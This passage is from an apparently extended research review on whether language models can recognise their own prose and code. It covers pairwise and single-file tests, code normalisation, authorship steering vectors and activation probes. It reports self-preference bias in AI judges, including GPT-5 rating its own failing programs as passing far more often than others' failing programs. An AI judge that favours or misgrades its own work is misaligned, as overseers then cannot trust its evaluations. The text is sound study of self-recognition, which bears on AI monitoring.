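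Versions of the test differed in whether the model saw one answer or two, and whether the answers appeared in the user's message or as the model's own earlier turns. When two answers appeared as earlier turns, the model was told that another model's text had replaced one of them. Thirteen models took every version.

Models usually scored higher when shown two answers than when shown one, and higher when the answers were in the user's message than when they appeared as the model's own turns. With two answers, a judge has about twice as much text and can compare the styles directly. But scores with two answers also varied more, with some judges close to perfect against certain authors and others well below chance.

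The coding results varied greatly between models. When the user's message contained two programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked their own at least about 80% of the time, as they did with the other three kinds of text. Qwen 3.0 80B was also well above chance. Opus did markedly worse on code when it reasoned before answering. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored significantly below chance on several kinds of text.

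Most judges' accuracy moved towards 50% when they saw a single answer instead of two. Opus 4.1 remained accurate on summaries, chats and safety questions, but lost much of its advantage on code. GPT-4.1 did well on all four kinds of text. Across all tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place with two answers to eighth with one, and Qwen 3.0 80B fell from third to twelfth. A high score on pairs of programs is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model would do with a single file.

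These differences explain much of the disagreement between the earlier studies. A model has a good chance of success when a test has only two candidates, one of which may be human. A test with ten named candidates also measures the model's assumptions about the other nine, and a yes-or-no test can measure little more than its tendency to claim code as its own.

### Evidence for the quality heuristic

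To measure how much models rely on quality, St. Amand and colleagues used ratings from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The ratings follow the Elo system, which comes from chess. In the standard formula, a model rated d points above another should win this share of votes:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. If judges claim the better answer, their accuracy should rise with their lead over the other author. The researchers fitted a straight line to test this:

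y = βx + α

Here y is a judge's accuracy against one author, and x is the judge's rating minus the author's. The slope β is the same for all judges, but α can differ by judge and kind of text. β therefore measures how the same judge's accuracy changes between weaker and stronger authors, not how judges differ overall.

With two answers in the user's message, accuracy rose by 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which the judge's rating exceeded the other author's. The average judge's predicted accuracy is 59.9% at equal ratings, about 75% against an author rated 100 points lower, and about 45% against one rated 100 points higher. The increase per 100 rating points was 9 percentage points when the two answers appeared as the model's own turns, and 5 or 6 in the tests with one answer. It was smaller with one answer partly because half of that score is the judge's accuracy on its own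 text, which does not depend on the other author.

Across the four versions of the test, the rating gap accounted for 23% to 34% of the variation in accuracy within each judge and kind of text. This share, called R², ranges from 0, where a fitted line explains none of the variation, to 1, where every point lies on the line.

St. Amand and colleagues also asked the judges which of the two answers was of higher quality, in almost the same words as the authorship question. Models that more often rated their own answer higher also more often identified it as their own. R² for this relationship was between 0.61 and 0.89, depending on the kind of text. When the judges saw only one answer, R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.75. The relationship may look weaker in that case because most scores were close to 50%, which leaves little variation to explain.

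The close match between preference and recognition could arise because models claim answers as their own when they look good, or because models rate answers highly when they recognise them as their own. Panickssery and colleagues argue for the second explanation. The Arena results are better evidence for the first, because people's votes cannot depend on whether a judge recognises its own text. Judges' accuracy fell, often to below chance, when the other author was much stronger. If a larger rating gap made recognition easier by bringing a larger difference in style, accuracy should have been higher in those cases too.

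### What remains at equal ratings

If quality were all that mattered, judges should score 50% against an author with the same rating. With two answers in the user's message, the fitted line was above 50% at equal ratings for 21 of the 23 rated judges, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above 50% for 17 of them. The table gives the predicted accuracy at equal ratings for some of the judges, of which only Gemini 2.5 Pro used step-by-step reasoning. The figures combine all four kinds of text because St. Amand and colleagues did not report them for code alone.

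| Judge | Two answers, user's message | One answer, user's message | Two answers, own turns | One answer, own turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% | 79.2% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% | 71.9% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.2% | 52.6% | 69.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% | 52.4% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 51.5% | 49.9% | 50.2% | 49.7% |
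| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0% | 45.9% | 51.3% | 51.3% |

Claude Opus 4.1 is the only one of these judges clearly above chance in every version, but its margin is small in the version that presents one answer as the judge's own turn. In that version, all twelve rated judges scored within five percentage points of 50%. The best of these models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse.

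Some of the predictions also depend heavily on extending the straight line beyond the data. For Llama 3.1 8B, the line gives 64.3% at equal ratings with two answers in the user's message, although the model scored below chance on several kinds of text. Llama had the lowest rating in the study, 82 points below the next rated model, so there are no data for this judge near equal ratings.

St. Amand and colleagues ran a more direct check by keeping only pairs of models within 20 rating points of each other. On the coding pairs, the correlation between a judge's rating and its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.27, as expected if stronger judges had been benefiting from the quality gap. With single programs, the correlation rose from 0.29 to 0.48, which the quality heuristic does not explain. Some judges still beat chance against models with similar ratings, but few comparisons were left, and many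 of those were between models from the same company. The researchers treat the results as preliminary.

Two models with the same rating may also differ considerably as programmers, because the ratings come from Arena's general text ranking. St. Amand and colleagues did not control for whether answers were correct. A judge that can spot a bug would tend to choose the working program, and if it writes better code than its rating suggests, it would often choose its own program without recognising its style.

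They did not control for length either. A model that writes long answers and favours long answers would beat chance even when the answers were rated equally. St. Amand and colleagues cite Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), who found that Llama 3 8B recognised its own prose less well when the texts were of similar length.

Whether length should count against recognition is debatable. Panickssery and colleagues point out that if a model uses its own wordiness to recognise its text, wordiness is part of the explanation and not a confounder. That is reasonable if the model can identify its own style as wordy, but a wordy model that picks the longer text whoever wrote it will get the same score. Testing a model that writes briefly can distinguish the two cases, because a model that recognises its own style should then choose the shorter text.

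The results at equal ratings are therefore good evidence that some models' choices contain information about authorship beyond the author's general quality, but they don't establish that this information is style. Establishing that for code would require pairs of programs that both work and are about the same length.

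## Whether a model can pick out its own code

Barkhordar and Thapa ran the most direct test so far of whether a model can pick out its own code by style. They did not match the programs in each pair for length, but they measured how well simple rules, such as always choosing the longer program, would have done on the same pairs. They also checked which programs worked. Two of their five models write short code, which helps distinguish recognition from a preference for long code.

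### The models, the exercises and the rules

GPT-5 was the only flagship among the five models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast are the small or fast members of their families, and DeepSeek-V3 is an older model with openly available weights. Each model attempted 571 Python exercises from three public collections: 257 basic tasks from MBPP, 164 functions from HumanEval, and 150 data-handling tasks from DS-1000 that use the pandas library for tables. GPT-5 used up its output limit on 45 exercises and returned no code, so the researchers left those out of the recognition tests.

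All the pairwise tests used MBPP. Its instructions allowed comments without asking for them, so the amount of documentation depended on each model's habits. The table shows how much these habits differed.

| Model | Lines per solution | Solutions with a docstring | Comments per solution | Exercises passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.6 | 100% | 2.55 | 70.8% |
| GPT-5 | 18.2 | 100% | 1.00 | 74.3% |
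| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 98% | 1.30 | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.5 | 26% | 0.33 | 72.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 7.3 | 17% | 0.08 | 69.6% |

The first four columns leave out exercises for which a model returned no code, but the pass rates count them as failures. This lowers GPT-5's pass rate, since it returned nothing on 16 MBPP exercises.

The researchers scored seven rules on every set of pairs: choose the longer solution, the shorter one, the one with a docstring, the one without a docstring, the one with type hints, the one without type hints, or the one with more comment lines. A tie counted as half a correct answer. For each set, they compared the model with the rule that scored highest. They picked that rule after seeing the results, so its score is the most that any one of the seven could have achieved.

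### Choosing between two solutions

GPT-5 picked its own solution over Grok 4 Fast's in 81.9% of 238 pairs, but this is weak evidence that it recognised its own code, because two simple rules would have scored higher. Always choosing the longer solution would have scored 97.5% on the same pairs, and choosing the one with a docstring would have scored 91.8%. When only one solution had a docstring, GPT-5 claimed that one as its own 85.4% of the time.

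The next table covers seven pairs of models. Both models in each pair wrote code, and both judged the same exercises. The classifier is the one described earlier, which counts short runs of characters.

| Models (X and Y) | X's solution longer | X picks its own | Y picks its own | Mean of the two | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 81.9% | 41.1% | 61.5% | 99.2% |
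| Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 81.2% | 29.3% | 55.3% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 78.8% | 30.5% | 54.7% | 98.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 83.9% | 31.0% | 57.5% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 64.1% | 39.5% | 51.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 47.9% | 31.5% | 39.7% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | 53% | 50.0% | 45.1% | 47.6% | 100.0% |

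Claude Haiku scored 83.9% at picking out its own code against DeepSeek-V3's and 31.5% against GPT-5's. The classifier separated Haiku's code from each opponent's almost perfectly, so GPT-5's code was no harder to tell apart from Haiku's. The opponents' code did differ in length. Haiku's solution was longer than DeepSeek-V3's in 89% of pairs, but longer than GPT-5's in only 33%.

The same pattern holds across all 14 results, where accuracy correlates with the share of pairs in which the judge's own solution is longer (r = 0.93). The fitted line has a slope of 0.54, so a judge whose solution is longer in 90% of pairs should score about 43 percentage points higher than one whose solution is longer in 10%. Judges and exercises recur, so the results are not independent and the correlation only describes the data. But it stays between 0.90 and 0.96 when any one judge is left out.

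With 14 results, a few could differ from 50% by luck. The researchers therefore used the Holm correction, which ranks results by p-value, the probability that guessing alone would produce a score at least that far from 50%. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/14, the next below 0.05/13, and so on until one fails. Eleven results passed, five above chance and six below. The other three were GPT-5 against Haiku, GPT-5 against Gemini, and Gemini against GPT-5, where both models documented nearly everything.

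DeepSeek-V3 and Grok, the two models that write brief code, failed the test that should have favoured recognition. DeepSeek-V3 picked the other model's solution as its own about 70% of the time against every opponent, and Grok picked GPT-5's on 59% of pairs. Both tended to pick the longer, better documented program. The quality heuristic predicts this if the two models rate documented code as better.

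DeepSeek-V3 may have had some reason to expect documented code. The MBPP instructions asked for code without explanation, but when DeepSeek-V3 judged the samples, it saw the task and not those instructions. If it documents more in ordinary use, it may have compared the samples with the way it usually writes code. Barkhordar and Thapa did not test this, but it would matter in a repository, where a model usually cannot see what the previous model was given to work from.

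Differences in correctness can't explain the results. Suppose a judge always claimed the working program and guessed when both programs worked or both failed. Its expected accuracy would be:

accuracy = 50% + (own pass rate − other pass rate) / 2

For Haiku against DeepSeek-V3, this gives 50 + (69.6 − 72.8)/2, or 48.4%, far below Haiku's score of 83.9%. GPT-5 passed about 79% of the MBPP exercises for which it returned code, and even that pass rate would have raised its score by only about five points.

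Averaging the two judges of a pair gives a fairer estimate of recognition, because it cancels any taste they share. Let p be the share of pairs on which X claims X's solution, and q the share on which Y claims X's solution. Y is right on the remaining 1 − q, so the mean accuracy is:

½[p + (1 − q)] = 50% + (p − q) / 2

If both models claim X's solution equally often, their mean accuracy is exactly 50%, however strongly they favour it. It rises above 50% only if X claims its own solutions more often than Y claims them. The average over the seven model pairs is 52.6%, so any ability to recognise their own code appears small. The highest value is 61.5%, for GPT-5 and Grok, and even this may only mean that GPT-5 favoured documented code more strongly than Grok did. The lowest is 39.7%, because Haiku claimed GPT-5's solutions in 68.5% of solution pairs and GPT-5 claimed them in only 47.9%.

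GPT-5 also failed to use type hints as a cue. It wrote them more often than Haiku did, and choosing the solution with type hints would have identified GPT-5's code in about 76% of their pairs. When its code was paired with Haiku's or Gemini's, GPT-5 chose the longer solution only about half the time, which suggests that it looked for documentation and guessed when both solutions had it.

GPT-5 and Gemini may have used more than length to pick out their own code, though the evidence is slight. In 13 pairs, the usual length difference was reversed and DeepSeek-V3's solution was longer than GPT-5's. GPT-5 still picked its own in 11 of them. Gemini picked its own in 10 of 13 such pairs, and Haiku in only 10 of 28. Choosing by length alone would have given the wrong answer in these pairs, but there are too few of them to settle whether GPT-5 and Gemini recognised their own code.

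The overall scores were more consistent than the individual answers. Gemini chose solution A on 75% of its pairs with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 did so on 29%, but correcting for these preferences changed no accuracy score by more than 1.5 points. When the researchers repeated Haiku's test against GPT-5 six months later, it again scored 31.5%. Haiku gave the same answer as before on 97.5% of the pairs shown in the same order, but on about three quarters of those shown in reverse order. A reworded prompt raised Haiku's accuracy to 39.0% and DeepSeek-V3's from 30.5% to 40.2%, both still below chance.

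### Judging one solution alone

The individual test, which used all three collections of exercises, is closer to the case of `parser.py`. Barkhordar and Thapa asked the model whether it had generated the code, judging by its coding style, naming conventions and usual approach. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the model's own code and for other models' code, followed by balanced accuracy.

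| Judge | HumanEval: own / others' | BA | MBPP: own / others' | BA | DS-1000: own / others' | BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% / 0% | 50.0% | 0% / 0% | 50.0% | 0% / 0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% / 2% | 51.1% | 0% / 2% | 49.4% | 5% / 6% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31% / 24% | 53.3% | 38% / 29% | 54.4% | 39% / 35% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% / 87% | 50.9% | 88% / 80% | 53.8% | 59% / 58% | 50.8% |
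| Grok 4 Fast | 97% / 89% | 54.0% | 76% / 72% | 51.9% | 89% / 72% | 58.2% |

Balanced accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between a model's "yes" rate on its own code and its "yes" rate on other code, and most of these gaps are small. The models differ far more in how readily they say "yes" at all. GPT-5 never answered "yes", and it declined to answer on 5% to 10% of the items, typically saying that it could not know whether it had generated the code. Haiku almost always said "no", as most models did when Bai and colleagues asked about prose. Gemini and Grok claimed most of the code they were shown, regardless of who had written it.

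Raw accuracy would make these policies look like differences in ability. On HumanEval, Haiku's raw accuracy was 66.9% and Gemini's was 38.4%, but their balanced accuracies were nearly equal, at 51.1% and 50.9%.

Only two of the 15 results remained significant after correction, both from Grok. The better one, on DS-1000, shows how little a "yes" is worth even there. One sample in three was Grok's own, so before Grok answered there was a 33% chance that it had written a given sample. Grok said "yes" to 89% of its own code and 72% of the rest, so after a "yes" the chance is:

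(0.89 × ⅓) / (0.89 × ⅓ + 0.72 × ⅔) ≈ 38%

The answer raises the chance by about five percentage points, so it would be of little use to a developer who wants to know where a file came from.

The other results may still contain a weak signal. In 10 of the 12 cases in which a model said "yes" at least once, it did so more often to its own code. DeepSeek-V3's answers on MBPP are the most interesting, because the other samples came from Haiku and Gemini, whose code is longer and better documented. DeepSeek-V3 usually claimed the other model's code when it saw the two side by side, but when it saw one sample at a time, it claimed 38% of its own and 29% of theirs. This difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but a simple preference for documented code would have led DeepSeek-V3 to claim more of the other models' code than its own.

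*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (2026) found that several models also gave nearly the same answer every time when asked whether a human or an AI wrote a program, while GPT-5-mini distinguished the two kinds of code well. Adding a list of features to look for enabled some of the failing models, including Llama, to tell the difference, but made GPT-5-mini worse at it. A model's tendency to repeat one answer can therefore depend on the prompt, and GPT-5 might have sometimes answered "yes" if the question had been worded differently.

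### Removing the visible cues

The pairwise results suggest that models rely on length and documentation, but longer and better documented code may differ in other ways too. Barkhordar and Thapa therefore normalised the MBPP solutions and repeated some of the tests. The two functions below, invented for illustration, show what normalisation does. Both count the even numbers in a list.

```python
def count_even(numbers: list[int]) -> int:
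    """Return how many of the numbers are even."""
    total = 0
    for number in numbers:
        # Even numbers leave no remainder
        if number % 2 == 0:
            total += 1
    return total
```

```python
def count_even(nums):
    c = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            c += 1
    return c
```

After normalisation, both become the same program:

```python
def count_even(v0):
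    v1 = 0
    for v2 in v0:
        if v2 % 2 == 0:
            v1 += 1
    return v1
```

The normaliser parses each program into a syntax tree and writes it out again in a standard layout. It keeps the names of top-level functions, because the tests call them, as well as imported names and text strings such as error messages. All of the five models' solutions that had passed their tests still passed after normalisation.

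Some differences survive, as they did with the two versions of `longest_word`. The average GPT-5 solution shrank from 18.2 lines to 10.3, while the averages for the other four models fell to between 6.1 and 8.4, so GPT-5 writes more code as well as more documentation. The researchers dropped pairs whose two solutions became identical, as in the example above. They dropped 7% to 11% of the pairs involving GPT-5 and more than a quarter of those between Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.

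They repeated four pairwise tests with the same judges and prompt. The table compares the results with those of the best simple rule and the trained classifier.

| Judge and opponent | Judge, original code | Judge, normalised | Best rule, normalised | Classifier, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 against Grok 4 Fast | 81.9% | 45.2% | 85.2% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 against GPT-5 | 30.5% | 56.5% | 85.9% | 93.1% |
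| Gemini 2.5 Flash against GPT-5 | 50.0% | 45.3% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 against GPT-5 | 31.5% | 35.3% | 84.0% | 95.1% |

GPT-5 lost its advantage and DeepSeek-V3 lost its disadvantage, as expected if documentation had been helping GPT-5 and misleading DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5's solutions were still usually longer than Grok's, so a judge relying on length would have continued to do well. GPT-5 instead fell to 45.2%, which again suggests that documentation was its main cue.

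Haiku seems to have relied on length itself. After normalisation, it chose the longer solution as its own in 64.5% of its pairs with GPT-5, although it had written the longer one in only 16%. Its accuracy therefore stayed well below chance.

The researchers also repeated eight tests in which a judge had to pick the solution that a named model wrote. Of the twelve repeated results, ten were between 43.6% and 57.8%, and none of these differed significantly from chance after correction. The other two were Haiku's result above and one of the naming tests, and in both the judge's choices followed the remaining difference in length.

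### What the gap means

After normalisation, the classifier still scored 93% to 96% on pairs that included GPT-5's code, so a lack of evidence about the author cannot explain the models' failure on those pairs. On other pairs, its score fell to between 58% and 83%, which shows that normalisation removed some of the evidence.

The comparison between a model and the classifier favours the classifier. For each pair of authors, the classifier learned from about 200 labelled solutions by each. If the researchers trained it afresh on normalised code, as seems likely, it could also learn how each author's code looks with `v0` and `v1` in place of ordinary names. The model had no examples, and Barkhordar and Thapa acknowledge that code with such generic names may look unlike any model's work. For that reason alone, a model might fail to recognise its normalised code even if it could recognise the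 same code in ordinary form.

The original code doesn't have this problem, and it shows the same gap. The classifier separated GPT-5's unedited solutions from Gemini's without error, while GPT-5 scored 45.1% and Gemini 50.0% on the same comparison. No simple rule did better than 52.9% on these pairs either. When both solutions were long and documented, a program that counts characters could still tell them apart, but neither model could pick out its own.

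The gap also appears with single solutions. The classifier correctly identified which of the five models wrote an original solution 73.4% of the time, and 40.7% after normalisation, where guessing would give 20%. The models' own yes-or-no answers about original code never exceeded 58.2% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. The tasks differ, but the classifier's score on original code is much further above chance.

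The experiment can't show why a model fails to recognise its own code. The model may have no accurate idea of how it writes, or it may have one and not apply it when asked. It may also apply an idea that is wrong for the samples, as DeepSeek-V3 appeared to do with documentation. The experiment also can't show how much each cue contributed, because normalisation removes comments, type hints, names and formatting all at once. Removing them one at a time would show that.

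### Stronger models and longer code

The most serious limit on these results is the choice of judges. GPT-5 was the only flagship model, and it never answered "yes", so the individual test could not measure any ability it had. Of the three models Panickssery and colleagues tested on prose, GPT-4 was the most capable and also the best at recognising its own writing. More capable judges than those Barkhordar and Thapa used may therefore do better on code too.

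St. Amand and colleagues tested some stronger models on code, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked their own program from a pair about 80% of the time or more. GPT-5 scored about as well against Grok and DeepSeek-V3, but its advantage over Grok disappeared when the documentation was removed. The same rules were not run on the Opus and Gemini Pro pairs, so documentation could also explain those models' high scores. However, they faced a larger range of opponents, so documentation would have to favour them more consistently than it favoured GPT-5 to explain their results.

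*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) had a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judge code one sample at a time. The samples were answers to programming problems and database queries, some written by DeepSeek and some by Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. DeepSeek accepted its own answers much more often than Qwen's. But Qwen made many more mistakes, and changing whether an answer was correct affected DeepSeek's response much more than adding a formatting prefix did.

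The researchers then trained the small model to produce answers that DeepSeek would take for its own. They never told it which answers were right, yet its accuracy on new programming problems rose by 5.4 percentage points. DeepSeek's judgements of authorship evidently also reflected whether the code was correct, so they are useful for training but only weak evidence that DeepSeek recognises its own style.

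The best reason to expect more from the latest models comes from prose. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name the author of stories, news articles and opinion pieces without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, far better than the near-random choices that Bai and colleagues saw in 2025. But for texts by the 24 models released in 2026, Opus 5.5 never correctly named the exact model, and Fable 5.2 did so for one text in 1,792. If these results carried over to code, a current Claude model might identify a program as Claude's but not whether its own version wrote it.

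There appears to be no published test of whether any of these models can recognise its own code, and none that uses whole source files. Barkhordar and Thapa used short Python solutions to public exercises, and each judge answered only once per item, with a single word or letter.

The small sample also limits the conclusions. With about 240 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around a score near 50% extends about six points either way. For the ten normalised results that did not differ significantly from chance, the intervals reached as far as 14 points from 50%, so some judges could have a modest ability, up to about 64% accuracy, that the experiment was too small to detect.

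In the pairwise test, the classifier identified the author on at least 98% of the original pairs in all seven comparisons. It used the same short programs that the models judged poorly, so a shortage of evidence was not the models' main obstacle. Longer files would give a model more evidence, but a longer file by DeepSeek-V3 would help it only if the extra code changed its assumption that the better documented program was its own.

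## What internal activations and further training add

A model may have information about who wrote a text even when its answers are no better than chance. This could be true even of GPT-5, which never identified a program as its own in Barkhordar and Thapa's individual test. Researchers have looked for this information in activations, the numbers a model computes while reading. They have also trained models on the recognition task to see whether the models improve. Almost all of this work used prose, and only the training experiments and a study of how models grade code included programs.

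### The authorship vector

A language model passes each token through layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for that token, called its activations, and the last layer's list determines the probabilities of the next token. Subtracting one list from another gives a direction, much as subtracting two positions on a map does. Researchers can measure how far a text's activations lie in that direction. They can also steer the model by adding the direction, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs, and see whether its answers change.

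Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, searched a small open chat model for a direction that represents authorship. Using four collections of prose, mostly summaries and continuations of existing texts, they showed the model one text at a time and compared the probability it gave to "yes" for its own text and for a human's. The probability was higher for its own text in 52% to 66% of cases, depending on the collection, which was significantly above chance in three of the four.

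The base model, which has learned to predict text but has not had training as a chat assistant (post-training), scored between 48.5% and 50.3%. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model learned about its own style during post-training. This is plausible, but a base model is also worse at answering questions in general, which may explain part of the difference.

Length explained much of the chat model's success when it chose between two texts. At first, it picked out its own text against other models' texts in all but one collection, but its texts were often longer. Once the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, it could barely tell its own from another chat model's, if at all, though it could still tell its own from a human's. Its remaining success could therefore come from recognising the style of chat models in general.

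The base model also used length, but it labelled the longer text as someone else's. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat model may have learned that it tends to write long texts, though a general bias towards longer texts would have led to the same choices.

To find the vector, they started with 734 pairs of texts that the chat model had judged correctly and with high confidence. They asked about authorship again in a multiple-choice format and kept the 290 pairs for which it got both texts right. They then averaged the activations for each kind of text and took the difference:

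v = mean(h_own) − mean(h_human)

Here h stands for the activations at a given layer. They removed the part of v that only reflected answering "A" or "B", "yes" or "no", or using words such as "I" and "he". They then scaled the rest to length 1, so that a multiplier could set the steering strength.

Adding three to six times this vector around the middle of the network made the model say it had written every text, whoever the author was, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any. In one example, the model first attributed an article about election lawsuits to a journalist, but after the vector was added it answered, "I think that I wrote this!" Adding the vector had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task about people's names, so the vector does not simply make the model say yes.

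The model also seems to use this direction without any steering. When the researchers removed it from the activations, the share of texts that the model claimed to have written fell from about 50% to under 30%. Adding the vector only to the activations of the text being judged could also change which of two texts the model picked as its own.

These experiments show how to control a model's claims of authorship, but not how to make them accurate. The vector was only weakly linked to correct recognition, with a correlation of 0.11 on the continuations between how strongly the model's own text activated the vector and how likely the model was to claim that text. The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, while those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical. The vector may therefore partly track the tone of a helpful assistant, which source code mostly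 lacks.

The base model provides the clearest sign that activations can contain information the model doesn't use. The vector was slightly more active on machine-written text than on human text in the base model too, but its activity was unrelated to the model's answers.

### Information missing from the answers

In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover such information from three chat models with about eight billion parameters each, using answers to questions on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. When asked about one text at a time, Qwen averaged 39.4% accuracy, Llama 48.7% and a DeepSeek model 48.8%.

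The researchers recorded the last layer's activations at the end of each text. From labelled samples, they extracted the 64 main directions for the model's own texts and another 64 for texts by others. For a new text with activations h, they measured how much of h lay along each set:

E_own = ‖V_ownᵀh‖

E_other = ‖V_otherᵀh‖

V_own and V_other hold the two sets of directions, and the double bars denote the length of the resulting list. If E_own was larger, the researchers attributed the text to the model. They then changed h to push the model towards the corresponding answer. Average accuracy rose to 83.3% for Qwen, 66.2% for Llama and 88.0% for DeepSeek.

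The comparison of E_own and E_other determined who had written the text, and the edit only made the model repeat that result. The method is therefore another trained classifier, which takes activations as input instead of characters. It was much better at separating machine text from human text than one model's text from another's. Qwen's accuracy rose to 99.5% against human answers, but only to 65.7% against Llama's.

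Zhou and colleagues argue that a model loses the information when it converts its activations into probabilities for the next token. But a model's vocabulary normally contains far more tokens than its activations contain numbers, so the complete list of probabilities can preserve almost everything in the activations. Their argument therefore does not fully explain why the information does not affect the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in particular.

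Finding a signal of authorship in the activations does not show that the model has any concept of its own style. Activations are computed from the text, so a model that represents text in detail will also represent differences between authors. A stricter test would give the same texts to an unrelated model and train a classifier on its activations. If that classifier did equally well, the first model would have no special access to its own authorship.

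In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) report even stronger natural traces. They had four small models summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences, and trained a linear classifier on each model's activations to separate that model's summaries from human ones. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen summary by the model above a randomly chosen human one, which is 50% for guessing. AUROC was at least 99.8% when the activations came from the article and summary together, and at least 98.5% when they came from the summary alone.

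Superficial differences do not seem to explain this. When the researchers removed capital letters and punctuation and kept only pairs of similar length, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

The result is weaker evidence that a particular model can be recognised. The classifier trained on Llama 3.1 8B's activations was 98.0% accurate when the machine summaries were Llama's own and 98.7% accurate when they were by Ministral, a model from another company, so it had evidently learned to detect machine-written summaries in general. The classifier trained on Ministral's activations was more specific. Its accuracy fell from 99.9% on Ministral's summaries to 77–81% on those by the Llama models.

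In a separate test, Ardoin and colleagues planted a signal in a model's text. While the model was writing, they added a random steering vector with 99.7% of its entries set to zero, which slightly changed the model's word choices. They then fed the finished text to the same model without steering and looked for traces of the vector in its activations.

A trained classifier reached an F1 of 99.1% at identifying which of two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each steered by a different vector, had written a text. Picking the copy whose vector the activations resembled more, with no trained classifier, was right 84.6% of the time. The trained classifier still reached 89.3% accuracy after another program had paraphrased the text. But classifiers trained on Llama's texts scored close to chance on texts by a steered Ministral.

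A planted signal is a kind of watermark. The developer has to add it while the model is writing, and anyone checking for it needs access to the model's activations. Detecting it is not evidence that a model could recognise an ordinary file such as `parser.py` as its own, because that file contains only whatever traces the model left naturally.

### Familiarity

A model could also favour its own text because the text is familiar, without identifying who wrote it. Models usually write tokens to which they assign high probability, so their own text tends to look likely to them when they read it again. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text looks to a model:

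PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(x_t | x_<t))

T is the number of tokens, and p(x_t | x_<t) is the probability the model assigns to token t given the tokens before it. The sum runs over all tokens. Suppose a line of code has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Its perplexity is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(−1/3), or 1.41. If the second token is instead an unusual variable name with a probability of 0.1, and the other probabilities don't change, perplexity doubles to 2.81.

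In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) linked perplexity to self-preference. They had models judge pairs of chat answers that people had already voted on. GPT-4, the most biased model, picked the answer people preferred 94.5% of the time when that answer was its own, but only 42.5% of the time when it was the other model's.

Wataoka and colleagues then compared judgements with perplexity for six older open models. Four favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, to a similar degree whether or not they had written one of the answers. For these models, familiarity could produce self-preference without any recognition. The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, so they could not test this explanation on it.

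Self-preference also occurs on code, where familiarity is only one possible cause. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models to judge whether programs would pass particular tests, and ran the tests to check. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say it passed if GPT-5 had written the program as it was if an unrelated model had. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 1 for Gemma 3 12B, meaning Gemma showed no self-preference. A model that writes a bug because it misunderstands a task may well miss the bug as a judge for the same reason, whether or not it recognises the code.

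Models do not necessarily use familiarity to judge whether they wrote a text. In Ackerman and Panickssery's continuation test, Llama's own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs, so choosing the text with lower perplexity would have been right almost every time. Yet the correlation between perplexity and the model's choices did not exceed 0.16 in any of their comparisons. Perplexity separated Llama's summaries from GPT-4's less reliably, with Llama's lower in 65% of pairs in one news collection and 77% in the other.

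How familiar a text looks to a model also depends on context. In the study by Ardoin and colleagues, perplexity separated a model's summaries from human ones with an AUROC of at least 97% when the model was given the article and the original instructions. Without them, the AUROC fell to between 32% and 52%. Ministral often assigned higher probability to the human summaries than to its own, perhaps because it had seen the BBC texts in training. If code behaves similarly, perplexity may be of little help to a model that opens `parser.py` without the request that led to it, and well-known public code may look more familiar to the model than code it wrote.

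G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, offer a reason why familiarity may not reach a model's answers. They measured entropy, or how uncertain a model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p_v ln p_v

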